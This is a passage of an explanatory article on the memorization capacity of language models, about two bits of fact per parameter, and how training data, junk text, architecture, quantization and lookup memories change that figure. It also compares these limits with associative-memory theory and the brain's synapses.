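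Some of it may not be stored information. The trained models did worse than a blind guess on strangers because they confidently gave them the wrong attributes. Comparing against such a bad baseline exaggerates the models' knowledge of familiar people. The researchers capped the baseline to limit this, but the cap is a blind guess among all the tokens in the vocabulary, which is far worse than a blind guess among 12 months. The random-string experiments don't have this weakness because their baseline is always 704 bits.

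The other measurements fit the same pattern:

| Measurement | Training data | What earns credit | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | Names and attributes | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts without sentences | Answers | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar, first score | Biographies | Names and attributes | About 1.7 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar, second score | Biographies | Every token | 2.5 to 3.3 |
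| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Every token | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | Every token | 3.95 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | Answers | 0.8 |

Experiments that score every token yield 2.5 bits per parameter or more, and those that score only facts or answers yield 2.3 or less.

A second possible explanation, training time, accounts for some of the difference between 3 and 4 bits per parameter but little of the difference between 2 and 3. The model that Tan and colleagues trained stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The sizes of their training sets imply that each string had appeared fewer than 400 times by step 16,000, well below the 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact and still found only about two bits per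 parameter.

The number of exposures is an imperfect measure here, because models get better at memorizing with practice. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that a model that has practiced memorizing random binary sequences needs fewer exposures to learn a new one. A large enough model could learn a sequence from a single exposure. A model trained only on random strings gets a lot of this practice.

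The biographies' wording doesn't account for most of the missing capacity either. The templates take up a fixed amount of capacity, which is small when there are millions of people to learn about, and even repeating one fixed biography of each person lowered the score for facts only slightly. The facts in the experiments by Basareh and colleagues had no sentences around them. If wording were the main reason for the gap, removing it should have brought the figure close to 3.6, but it stayed near 2.

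That comparison is imperfect because Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest model that got every fact right, whereas the random-string method takes the highest total, even if the model knows most strings only in part. Models store fewer bits per parameter when they have to learn their data more completely. For example, an adapter that Tan and colleagues tested on a larger model stored 1.9 bits per parameter when it had learned 93% of its data, and 2.2 when it had twice as much data and had learned 54%. A difference of that size would explain some of the gap but not most of it.

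The last difference, and the hardest to rule out, is how a model retrieves what it has stored. When a model recites a random string, it is always given the exact tokens that came before. With 35,700 strings in the training set, the first two tokens are nearly always enough to identify the string, and the other 62 tokens, worth 682 bits, follow in a fixed order. In a biography, a name leads to only 47.6 bits, and the model must retrieve each of them from the name in whatever order the sentences come. In the work of Basareh and colleagues, each combination of a thing and a relation led to a single answer of about 14 bits. If recognizing a cue uses parameter capacity, facts will need more capacity per bit than long strings do.

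None of these teams tested that idea by giving models long and short answers to the same number of cues and scoring every token. The fixed biographies are a partial test, because there too the model could rely on the exact preceding text. Its score for facts was no higher, but that score left out the memorized sentences, so it can't show whether the model stored more in total.

Two bits per parameter is the more suitable figure for a comparison with what people know, because answering the questions in Hinton's argument requires recalling facts in response to a cue, not remembering details such as where on the page the answer appeared. The figure of 3.6 bits is closer to a measure of the total capacity of a model's parameters, including capacity that can be filled with things no one would ask about.

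## How training, data and design change what a model stores

The models that stored two bits of fact per parameter had close to ideal conditions. They were trained only on biographies and were shown every fact 1,000 times. In the later experiments of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li changed one condition at a time and measured the capacity ratio again. Removing two-thirds of the parameters in a model's layers barely changed the ratio, but filling the training text with useless facts cut it by as much as a factor of 20.

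### How often each fact appears

The drop to about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures comes more from unfinished learning than from a lack of room, since models of the same design store twice as much after longer training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, made little difference with 1,000 exposures, but the researchers had to tune it carefully with 100.

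One pass through the training text can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, a million times. A private person's employer might come up once. Facts in web training data therefore appear at very different rates, and no single capacity ratio applies to all of them.

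### Useless facts in the training text

Much of the web consists of details that appear once and nobody will ask about, such as the serial number of some product. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mix of biographies from two invented populations. One token in eight came from a "useful" population of up to a million people. The other seven came from 100 million other people, whose biographies served as junk.

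With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures to each, the training text has 20 million useful biographies and about 140 million junk ones. The average junk person appears only once or twice, too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The score measures only what the model has stored about the useful people.

The researchers reported each result as a loss compared with 100 exposures and no junk, where models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Dividing 1 bit by each loss gives the approximate ratios:

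| Other seven-eighths of the text | Exposures to each useful fact | Loss | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 million random people | 100 | 20-fold | 0.05 |
| 100 million random people | 300 | 3-fold | 0.33 |
| 100 million random people | 600 | 1.5-fold | 0.67 |
| 100 million random people | 1,000 | 1.3-fold | 0.77 |
| 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 million random people, useful text labeled | 100 | 2-fold | 0.5 |
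| 100 million random people, useful text labeled | 300 | None | 1 |

The choice of baseline makes the result for 1,000 exposures look better than it is. Without junk, models store 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so the junk still reduced storage by a factor of about 2.6. The run with junk also took 80 times as much training as 100 exposures without it.

When the junk repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people, the model stored as much about the useful people as it did with no junk, so the extra text alone didn't cause the loss. The model probably soon stores the facts about those 1,000 people. Their biographies then produce almost no prediction errors, so they barely change the parameters. Biographies of new people keep producing errors, and each error pushes the parameters toward facts that will hardly ever come up again and disturbs facts that were partly stored. The experiment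 doesn't isolate this mechanism, but it would explain both results.

The label in the last two rows was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The model was given no explanation of the token, but during training it could learn that facts after it tend to recur. With the token, the capacity loss at 100 exposures fell from 20-fold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get the same effect by putting a page's web domain, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of its text.

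Real web text is probably less harmful than this junk, which is nearly all random facts about strangers, because ordinary prose has patterns that a model can learn and reuse. The 20-fold loss shows how severe the harm can be, and isn't an estimate for any released model.

Training a model on the same facts in more than one format can also worsen its recall in one of them. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters was trained on biographies of 15,000 invented people until each fact had appeared 5,780 times, and it recalled 83.8% of the facts. When training also included the same facts as questions and answers, the model answered nearly all of the questions correctly but did much worse on the biographies. The paper attributes this to competition for limited capacity. But at two bits per parameter, a model of that size should have room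 for about 4,700 bits per person, some 90 times the information in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Unless the biographies were extremely long, the problem was probably more in training than in capacity.

### Feed-forward layers and gates

Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In GPT-2, the feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of the parameters in these layers, and many researchers think a model stores its facts there. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

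Removing the feed-forward layers takes away many of a model's parameters, so it also takes away much of the model's total storage, even when the ratio of bits to parameters stays the same. The result shows that an attention parameter can hold as many bits as a feed-forward one if training lasts long enough. With only 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers lowered the ratio by more than a factor of 1.5, but shrinking them to a quarter of their size made almost no difference.

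With short training, models built on the designs of Llama and Mistral, a model family from the French company of the same name, also stored less than GPT-2. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as they did, even when they used the best of three learning rates. A gap of that size could mean answering 70% of questions correctly instead of 90%. At 1,000 exposures they matched GPT-2, except that those under 10 million parameters stored slightly less.

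To find the cause, the researchers undid Llama's differences from GPT-2 one at a time. In larger models, the gated feed-forward layer was the difference that mattered. A standard layer multiplies a token's numbers by one set of weights, applies a simple function to the results, and multiplies those by another set. A gated layer starts with two sets of weights and multiplies their results together, which makes it harder to train. Training in a common 16-bit number format sometimes failed for gated models with fewer than 100 million parameters, while GPT-2 models trained reliably in it up to a billion. In tiny models, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also mattered. Llama's tokenizer splits a year such as 1991 into four tokens, while GPT-2's keeps it as one.

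In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested small added layers called Canon layers, which blend each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. They add less than half a percent to the parameters of the smallest standard GPT-2. At 100 exposures, they raised Llama's capacity by 10–15%, recovering about half of what it had lost to the gates. Adding them to GPT-2 models with standard layers did not reduce capacity.

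The same tests found about 40% more knowledge in models that replace attention with a running summary of the text so far. The tests used 100 exposures, at which models usually store about 1 bit per parameter, so a 40% gain still leaves these models well below the two-bit limit. Allen-Zhu chose short training for these comparisons because differences between designs mostly disappear with longer training. The results therefore show which designs learn facts faster, not that any design can hold more.

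### Models that use a few parameters at a time

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. This saves computation because most of the parameters are inactive for any given token. If inactive parameters could not store facts, such a model would hold far fewer facts than its size suggests.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts in each layer. Where a token is represented by d numbers, each attention layer has 4d² parameters and each expert has 2d², so the 32 experts have 64d². A token uses the attention layer and one expert:

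(4d² + 2d²) ÷ (4d² + 64d²) = 6 ÷ 68 ≈ 8.8%

After 1,000 exposures, the mixture-of-experts model stored about 1.5 bits per parameter, counting idle parameters. This capacity ratio was 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. It would have been about 11 times lower if only the parameters in use counted. Different experts can store different facts, and answering a question about one person requires only the parameters that hold the answer.

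The reduction in stored knowledge at 100 exposures is less certain. It was a factor of 1.5 in the 2024 experiments, but Allen-Zhu wrote in the later part of *Physics of Language Models* that a 32-expert model may acquire ten times less knowledge than an ordinary one. The difference is hard to explain because the two sets of experiments used the same number of experts, the same way of assigning tokens to them and nearly the same training settings. Slower learning is plausible, since each expert trains on only a small share of the tokens. Adding Canon layers recovered at least half of the loss.

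### Rounding the parameters after training

Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each parameter with fewer binary digits so that the model takes up less memory. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized their trained models, using 1,000 of the biographies to guide the rounding. Going from 16 binary digits to 8 had almost no effect on how much the models stored, even when they were filled to the limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 4 digits, they stored 0.7 bits per parameter.

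An 8-bit parameter can take 256 values, but a 4-bit parameter can take only 16. Rounding to 4 bits evidently erases distinctions that keep the model's stored facts separate. The loss was even larger for facts made of long strings or drawn from a wide range of possible values.

A file of a given size could hold about 1.4 times as many facts with an 8-digit model as with a 4-digit model that has twice as many parameters. A full model stores 2 bits of knowledge per 8-digit parameter, or 25% of the space, but only 0.7 bits per 4-digit parameter, or 17.5%. This comparison applies to this method of rounding after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-digit models may need rounding during training, which they didn't test.

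### Running the same layers several times

Looped models, which send each token through the same layers several times, store two bits per parameter, the same as ordinary models. But *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports looped models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, that matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most tests.

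The researchers traced the advantage to how well the models used their stored knowledge. In one experiment, models had to solve arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations without writing down any steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so there were few basic facts to learn and the difficulty lay in combining them. A two-layer model got 7.5% of the hardest problems right when it ran through its layers once, and 78% when it looped through them six times. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation as the six passes but has far more parameters, got 34.8%.

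The 1.4-billion-parameter model shows the same effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. It scored 41% after one pass through its layers and 67% after four, with identical parameters and therefore identical stored content. Part of the gap may arise because its developers designed it for four passes. Even so, exam scores can differ widely with the same stored content, which is a reason for caution when using tests to compare what models and people know.

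In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in models of about 200 million parameters trained on web text. Running each of 12 layers up to three times cut the prediction error on mathematics by 22%, to below that of an ordinary model with 36 layers. On questions that require everyday knowledge, the looped model answered 50.1% correctly and the 36-layer model 52.3%.

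They then added about 10 million parameters as a bank of memory slots that the layers could read from. Accuracy on the everyday questions ranged from 47.2% to 51.1% across three settings for how readily the model used the slots at the start of training. Only the best setting beat the looped model without a memory, so the evidence that the slots add knowledge is weak.

### Separate lookup memories

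An ordinary model has to compute what a name refers to. An earlier study found that one model took about six layers to go from representing "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a country to representing it as a particular woman. Looking the phrase up in a table should take a single step. Several designs published in 2026 include such a table, and *NGM* (2026) lists LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that have one.

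The most detailed test is by Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Their memory, called Engram, works as follows:

1. It takes the last two or three tokens of the text so far, such as the end of "Princess of Wales".
2. A fixed formula turns these tokens into row numbers in a very large table.
3. The model fetches those rows, whose numbers it learned during training like any other parameters.
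4. A gate compares the rows with the context and decides how much of them to let through. This helps when a phrase is ambiguous, or when two phrases happen to share a row.

The model fetches the same small number of rows however large the table is, so developers can enlarge the table with almost no extra computation.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a table uses parameters better than experts do by comparing two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One model had 72 experts per layer, while the other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters saved for the table. The table raised the score on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on PopQA, which asks short factual questions about people, places and works, from 19.2% to 19.4%. The gain was larger on a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 50.9% to 55.9%.

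If a parameter in the table held many more facts than one in an expert, the trivia scores should have gained the most, but they did not. The researchers attribute the gains to the table saving the early layers from piecing together familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. In their measurements, the fifth layer of the model with the table did work that the other model did at around its twelfth layer.

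The table held much of the model's factual knowledge. With the table switched off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. However, switching off a part that a model relies on can do more damage than just removing what was stored there, so the table may hold a smaller share of the facts than these scores suggest.

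In smaller models with a fixed total size, results were best when the table got 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and larger shares did worse. Enlarging the 5.7-billion-parameter table to 18.5 billion, with everything else unchanged, raised the TriviaQA score by only another 1.1 points, though the researchers think the enlarged model needed more training.

Cheng and colleagues measured test scores and prediction error, not bits per parameter, so their work doesn't change the two-bit figure. *MemoryLLM* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that tables raise it. Its model, whose feed-forward layers are turned into lookup tables after training, predicted text worse than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. It did better only when the parameters in the tables weren't counted.

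Lookup memories can also add facts to a finished model reliably. In *User as Engram* (2026), recall fell from 68% to 35% as the number of facts trained together into a shared table rose from 100 to 1,000. When each fact had its own rows, the best models recalled at least 98% throughout. In *Engram Injection* (2026), with a fixed amount of training, a set of shared parameters recalled all of 20 facts but only 39% of 150, while a separate memory recalled all 150.

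That separate memory used about 220 kibibytes per fact, or 1.8 million bits of storage. At two bits of knowledge per parameter, a birth date takes about eight parameters, which occupy 128 bits of storage in the usual 16-bit format. Keeping facts separate made them easy to retrieve but took roughly 14,000 times as much space.

### What a trillion parameters could hold

Hinton said the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections. The table below applies three of the measured ratios to a model of that size. It compares the totals with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 14 billion bits for English Wikipedia and textbooks, and with invented biographies, which contain about 50 bits each.

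| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Total stored | Multiple of Wikipedia and textbooks | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 2 trillion bits | 143 | 40 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 1 trillion bits | 71 | 20 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 50 billion bits | 3.6 | 1 billion |

Two models with the same number of parameters could differ by a factor of 40 in how much knowledge they store, depending only on what text they were trained on and how often it was repeated.

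All three ratios come from models with far fewer than a trillion parameters. The largest model in the main experiments had about half a billion, and the junk-data experiments included useful data about at most a million people. Nobody has measured the capacity ratio of a trillion-parameter model by filling it with known facts.

Two bits per parameter is a ceiling for good conditions, and it would be hard to find enough text for a trillion-parameter model to reach it. A biography has about 54 words, so at least 54 tokens. Showing a model 40 billion biographies 1,000 times each would take over 2 quadrillion tokens, about 280 times the 7.7 trillion used for the looped models. The middle row would take about 108 trillion tokens, and the bottom row about 43 trillion, including the junk. Denser text would need fewer tokens, but much of the web is less dense than these biographies. A released model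 with a trillion parameters therefore probably stores well under 2 trillion bits of fact.

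## How connection strengths store many facts at once

The weights that store Marie Curie's birthplace also store many other facts. These facts can interfere with one another, but the network can still recall each one correctly if what it retrieves is closer to the right answer than to any other.

An associative memory is a network that takes a cue and returns the answer that goes with it. The version below dates from 1972 and consists of one matrix, or grid, of weights.

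### Four capitals in 16 weights

Suppose a network represents each country by a list of four numbers, its cue vector, and each capital by another four, its answer vector:

| Fact | Cue vector | Answer vector |
|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Japan → Tokyo | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Kenya → Nairobi | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Peru → Lima | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |

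Every number in the cue connects to every number in the answer, which takes 4 × 4 = 16 weights. To store a fact, multiply each answer number by each cue number and add the product to the weight that connects them. After France and Japan, the weights are:

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Answer 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Answer 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
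| **Answer 4** | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The top-left weight is 2 because both facts added 1 to it. The top-right weight is 0 because the France fact added 1 and the Japan fact subtracted 1.

Looking up France means multiplying each row by France's cue, number by number, and adding up the products within the row. This gives (6, 2, −2, −6), which is four times the vector for Paris plus two times the vector for Tokyo. The Tokyo part is interference, which appears because the cues for France and Japan agree in three of their four places. Choosing a capital means multiplying the output by each answer vector in the same way and taking the highest score. Paris scores 16 and Tokyo 8, so the memory correctly returns Paris.

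After Kenya and Peru are added in the same way, France's cue gives (6, −2, 2, −6), which scores 16 for Tokyo and only 8 for Paris. The memory now returns the wrong capital for France, although nobody removed the right one. The error arises because both new cues overlap with France's and both new answers happen to resemble Tokyo.

A different setting of the 16 weights would return all four capitals exactly, so the failure comes from the rule used to set them, which simply adds up products. Neuroscientists call this rule Hebbian after Donald Hebb, the psychologist who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

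### Why storage grows with the number of weights

Language models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two random vectors of d numbers each overlap only about 1/√d as much as a vector overlaps with itself. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for a memory with n facts.

Scale the scores so that the right answer gets about 1. Each other fact then adds something to the score of a wrong answer, but only as far as both its cue and its answer overlap with the ones in question. That contribution is about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so n contributions partly cancel and add up to about √n times one of them:

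interference ≈ √n ÷ d

With vectors of 1,000 numbers and 10,000 facts, the interference is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. Quadrupling the number of facts would double the interference, and doubling the vector length would halve it. A memory with vectors twice as long can therefore hold about four times as many facts at the same level of interference. It has twice as many neurons and, because the matrix has d² weights, four times as many weights, so the number of facts it can hold grows in proportion to the number of weights.

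This is possible because the cues overlap. Cues at right angles to one another would not interfere, but a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 of them, so a million weights would hold only 1,000 facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) point this out in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*.

According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026), a question with k right answers takes k times as much capacity to store as a question with one.

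### The exact limit for one matrix

A right answer has to beat the strongest of all the wrong ones, and the strongest of many random scores is well above the typical one. Among n scores it is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. Setting this equal to the right answer's score of 1 gives the limit:

d² = 2 n ln n

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this is the exact threshold for large memories with random vectors. If d² is larger, some setting of the weights gets every fact right, and if it is smaller, none does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) had independently reached the same number in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* by applying methods from statistical physics to a simplified version of the problem.

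By this formula, a million weights (d = 1,000) can hold about 46,500 facts. The Hebbian sum needs d² = 8 n ln n, so it can hold only about 13,200. At that size the typical interference is just 0.115, but it affects the scores of right answers as well as wrong ones. For one of the 13,200 facts, the right answer's score will fall to about 0.5 while a wrong answer's score rises to 0.5.

Barnfield and colleagues reach the limit by keeping the Hebbian sum for most facts and using a small part of the matrix to correct the few that it stores weakly. Giorlandino and colleagues found that in the best matrices every right answer scores just above its strongest competitor, whereas with the Hebbian sum the right answers' scores vary widely. Ordinary training with prediction errors, the method used for language models, produced these better matrices in both teams' simulations.

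A memory that exceeds the limit still holds partial knowledge of its facts, which would count for something when knowledge is measured in bits. With one fact for every weight, more than 20 times the limit at this size, the Hebbian sum would still typically rank the right answer above 84% of the others.

### From one matrix to a transformer

To recall a fact, a language model must first find the cue in the text. In the question "In what year was George Washington born?", the cue is the combination of Washington and birth year, and the other words matter little. Nichani and colleagues designed a task in which the model had to find a subject token and a relation token among random tokens and produce the matching answer.

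Their model was a transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and Llama, with only one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. They proved that it can answer every question if the number of parameters in either layer is proportional to the number of facts, give or take logarithmic factors. In the proof, some of the attention weights pick out the subject and the relation, and either the remaining attention weights or the feed-forward layer serves as the associative memory.

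The models they trained behaved as the proof suggests. The number of facts a model could learn rose in proportion to its total parameters across many model shapes. Extra feed-forward parameters could make up for missing attention parameters, as long as the attention layer was big enough to find the cue. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without feed-forward layers still store two bits per parameter.

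The logarithmic factors matter when counting bits because a fact that picks out one of n answers carries log₂ n bits. Storing n such facts at a constant number of bits per parameter therefore takes a number of parameters proportional to n log n. The proof by Nichani and colleagues allowed the number to grow faster than that. *MLPs are Hebbians* gave a way to set the weights of feed-forward layers that needs only a number proportional to n log n. It also showed that a feed-forward layer is mathematically equivalent to a Hebbian memory whose cues have first passed through the layer's earlier weights.

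### Theory and the figure of two bits

The threshold for one matrix can be turned into bits per weight. The 46,500 facts each pick out one of 46,500 answers, which takes 15.5 bits, so the million weights hold about 721,000 bits. In general:

n log₂ n ÷ d² = 1 ÷ (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per weight

The Hebbian sum reaches a quarter of that, or 0.18. Memories of practical size store somewhat more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues propose a correction that fits their simulations. With it, a million weights would store roughly 67,000 facts, or a little over one bit per weight.

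Neither figure is two bits per parameter, and there's no reason to expect that, because the calculation covers a single matrix with fixed random vectors, while a language model also trains its vectors and passes them through many layers. Even a small design change alters the number of bits per parameter. Giorlandino and colleagues analyzed a matrix made by multiplying two thin ones, as in a network with a narrow middle layer. When the middle layer is a quarter as wide as the vectors, their formula gives about 0.9 bits per parameter instead of 0.72.

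Theory explains why capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, but nobody has derived the constant of proportionality for a full transformer. The figure of two bits per parameter comes from measurement. The best recipe in *MLPs are Hebbians* needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained feed-forward layer to store the same facts, so training finds settings that mathematicians can't yet write down.

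### Cover's limit of two labels per weight

The number two also appears in an older result about a single artificial neuron, which outputs yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no if it's negative. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many random input patterns such a neuron can label correctly when a coin toss decides the right label for each.

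There are 2ᴺ ways to label N patterns yes or no. Cover's formula gives the number of these labelings that a neuron with d weights can produce. Their share of the total equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. If N is 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and by symmetry the chance is exactly one half. When d is large, the share drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as N passes 2d. A neuron with 1,000 weights can almost certainly learn random labels for 1,800 patterns, but almost certainly not for 2,200.

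Each label is worth one bit, so the limit is two bits per weight. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner used a different method to reach the same limit. She calculated how much of the space of possible weights still works as patterns are added. Her method also covers patterns that aren't evenly split between yes and no. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) notes that good algorithms can reach the limit.

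The result also holds for a network in which every neuron receives input from every other, because Cover's problem applies to each neuron separately. A network of N neurons can hold up to 2N patterns of N bits each, or 2N² bits in about N² weights, which is again two bits per weight.

The match between Cover's limit and the two bits in language models is most likely a coincidence, though *How much do language models memorize?* mentions the older figure as background to its own. Cover's limit is for one layer with weights of unlimited precision and evenly split yes-or-no labels. The two bits in language models are for facts stored across a whole transformer, and that figure depends on how long training lasts. Language models also store 3.5 to 4 bits per parameter of random text, which would be impossible if Cover's limit applied to them. For a single matrix that has to pick one answer out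 of many, a task much closer to recalling a fact, the limit is 0.72.

Even a simple network can exceed the limit with a different design. Alemi (2015), in *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity*, simulated a network with 100 visible neurons and a larger hidden layer. The information stored per trained connection grew exponentially with the size of the hidden layer and went well above two bits. But he didn't count the fixed random connections into the hidden layer, and the network didn't have to recover patterns from damaged versions.

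### Hopfield and Willshaw networks

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns so that each can be recovered from part of itself. It uses the Hebbian sum, with each pattern serving as both cue and answer. It can store up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron, so a network of 1,000 neurons holds around 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each. That is 140,000 bits in a million weights, or about 0.14 bits per weight. Adding neurons increases both the number of patterns and the length of each one, so the total number of bits again grows in proportion to the number of weights.

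The weights in these networks can take any value. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) calculates that restricting every weight to +1 or −1 lowers the best possible capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.83. This is close to the limit, since a binary weight can hold at most one bit. With the Hebbian sum, rounding the weights to two values reduces capacity only from 0.14 to about 0.10. Fine precision adds little capacity in these networks, just as the extra precision of a 32-bit parameter adds little in language models.

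In all these examples, half the neurons are active in each pattern, but activity in the brain is much sparser. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, cite an estimate that about 1% of neurons are active in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. Sparse patterns overlap less, so a network can store more of them, though each carries less information. In the extreme case, the number of patterns can grow with the square of the number of neurons, according to *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015).

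Sparse patterns also suit simple learning rules. As patterns get sparser, the Hebbian sum approaches the best possible capacity, which by Feng and Brunel's formulas is 0.72 bits per weight in the limit. The figure is the same for one matrix of facts, probably because in both cases a few correct signals must exceed the largest of many random ones. However, the Hebbian sum approaches the best possible capacity very slowly, and at 1% activity it still reaches only about a third of it.

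David Willshaw's 1969 network stores many pairs of patterns using connections that can only be off or on. Each connection is off at first and switches on permanently the first time the neurons at both ends are active in the same pair of patterns. With sparse patterns, such a network can hold up to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 bits per connection, the maximum that *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) gives for this task.

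### A network with 100 trillion connections

These limits can be multiplied by the brain's 100 trillion synapses:

| Network | Bits per connection | Total for 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, evenly split patterns (Cover, Gardner) | 2 | 200 trillion bits |
| Best possible, binary weights (Krauth and Mézard) | 0.83 | 83 trillion |
| Best possible, one matrix of facts (Barnfield and colleagues) | 0.72 | 72 trillion |
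| Willshaw network | 0.69 | 69 trillion |
| Hebbian sum, one matrix of facts | 0.18 | 18 trillion |
| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 14 trillion |
| Hopfield network, binary weights | 0.10 | 10 trillion |

Even the lowest total is five times the 2 trillion bits that a trillion-parameter language model could hold under ideal conditions, and about 700 times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* arrives at about one bit per synapse by a different method. It starts with a raw capacity of 5 to 10 bits per synapse, based on a synapse's strength and which neurons it connects, and divides by ten to allow for redundancy. Its total is a quadrillion bits because it assumes ten times as many synapses.

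So if a person knows fewer facts than a language model, the number of connections isn't the reason. But the totals depend on assumptions that a brain may not meet.

One assumption is that the patterns are random. Real memories resemble one another, and similar cues interfere more. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, the number of parameters needed rises as the cues and answers cluster more tightly. Similar facts also contain less information, because part of each follows from the others, so the loss in bits is hard to estimate.

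The connections are also assumed to be precise and to exist wherever they would be useful. Feng and Brunel point to evidence that synapses in the hippocampus and neocortex have a few distinct strengths instead of a continuous range. A biological neuron also either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, and even nearby excitatory neurons in the cortex connect only about 10% of the time. None of these limits appears to reduce storage capacity very much. Binary weights reduce it by a factor of about 2.4 at best, and Feng and Brunel show that excitatory connections combined with general inhibition can replace positive and negative weights. Networks with fewer connections per neuron store more in each connection.

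The top three rows of the table also assume an ideal learning rule. The best setting for each synapse depends on all the other memories, and that information presumably isn't available to the synapse when it changes. The Hebbian sum needs only the activity of the two neurons that the synapse connects, but its capacity is three-quarters lower for facts and more than nine-tenths lower for evenly split patterns. *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* reports a widely held but unproved belief that networks which recall a pattern from part of it can store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

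The brain may be able to use better learning rules. Alemi's network learned with a rule that uses only the activity of the connected neurons and the total input to the receiving neuron. He also notes that a theory of optimal storage correctly predicted the range of synaptic strengths in Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, which suggests that some real neurons work near their storage limit. But his simulations used a fixed set of patterns and could present each one up to 5,000 times, whereas a person may meet a fact only once or twice and then learn other things that can overwrite it.

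## How much released models know for their size

Experimenters could measure two bits of knowledge per parameter because they had written the training data and knew every fact in it. Nobody has a list of every fact in a released model's training data, so researchers can only ask the model questions and compare its score with those of larger and smaller models.

How much a model appears to know for its size depends heavily on the choice of test questions. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents relevant to it. Lu and colleagues found that the number of facts a model can memorize grows in proportion to its size. If small models already store the common facts, the extra facts in a larger model will mostly be rare ones, which a test of easy questions won't measure.

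In 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, published Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a test designed to measure knowledge of rare facts. "Incompressible" means that a model can't work out the answer and must have stored it to answer correctly. Li put 1,400 questions to 201 models.

### Questions in seven grades of obscurity

Li drew 557 questions from Wikidata and 345 from databases of computer scientists and their papers, generated another 401 with GPT-5, and wrote 97 by hand. About four-fifths of the GPT-5 questions turned out to be easy, whatever difficulty Li asked for, because a model can't write a question about a fact it hasn't learned.

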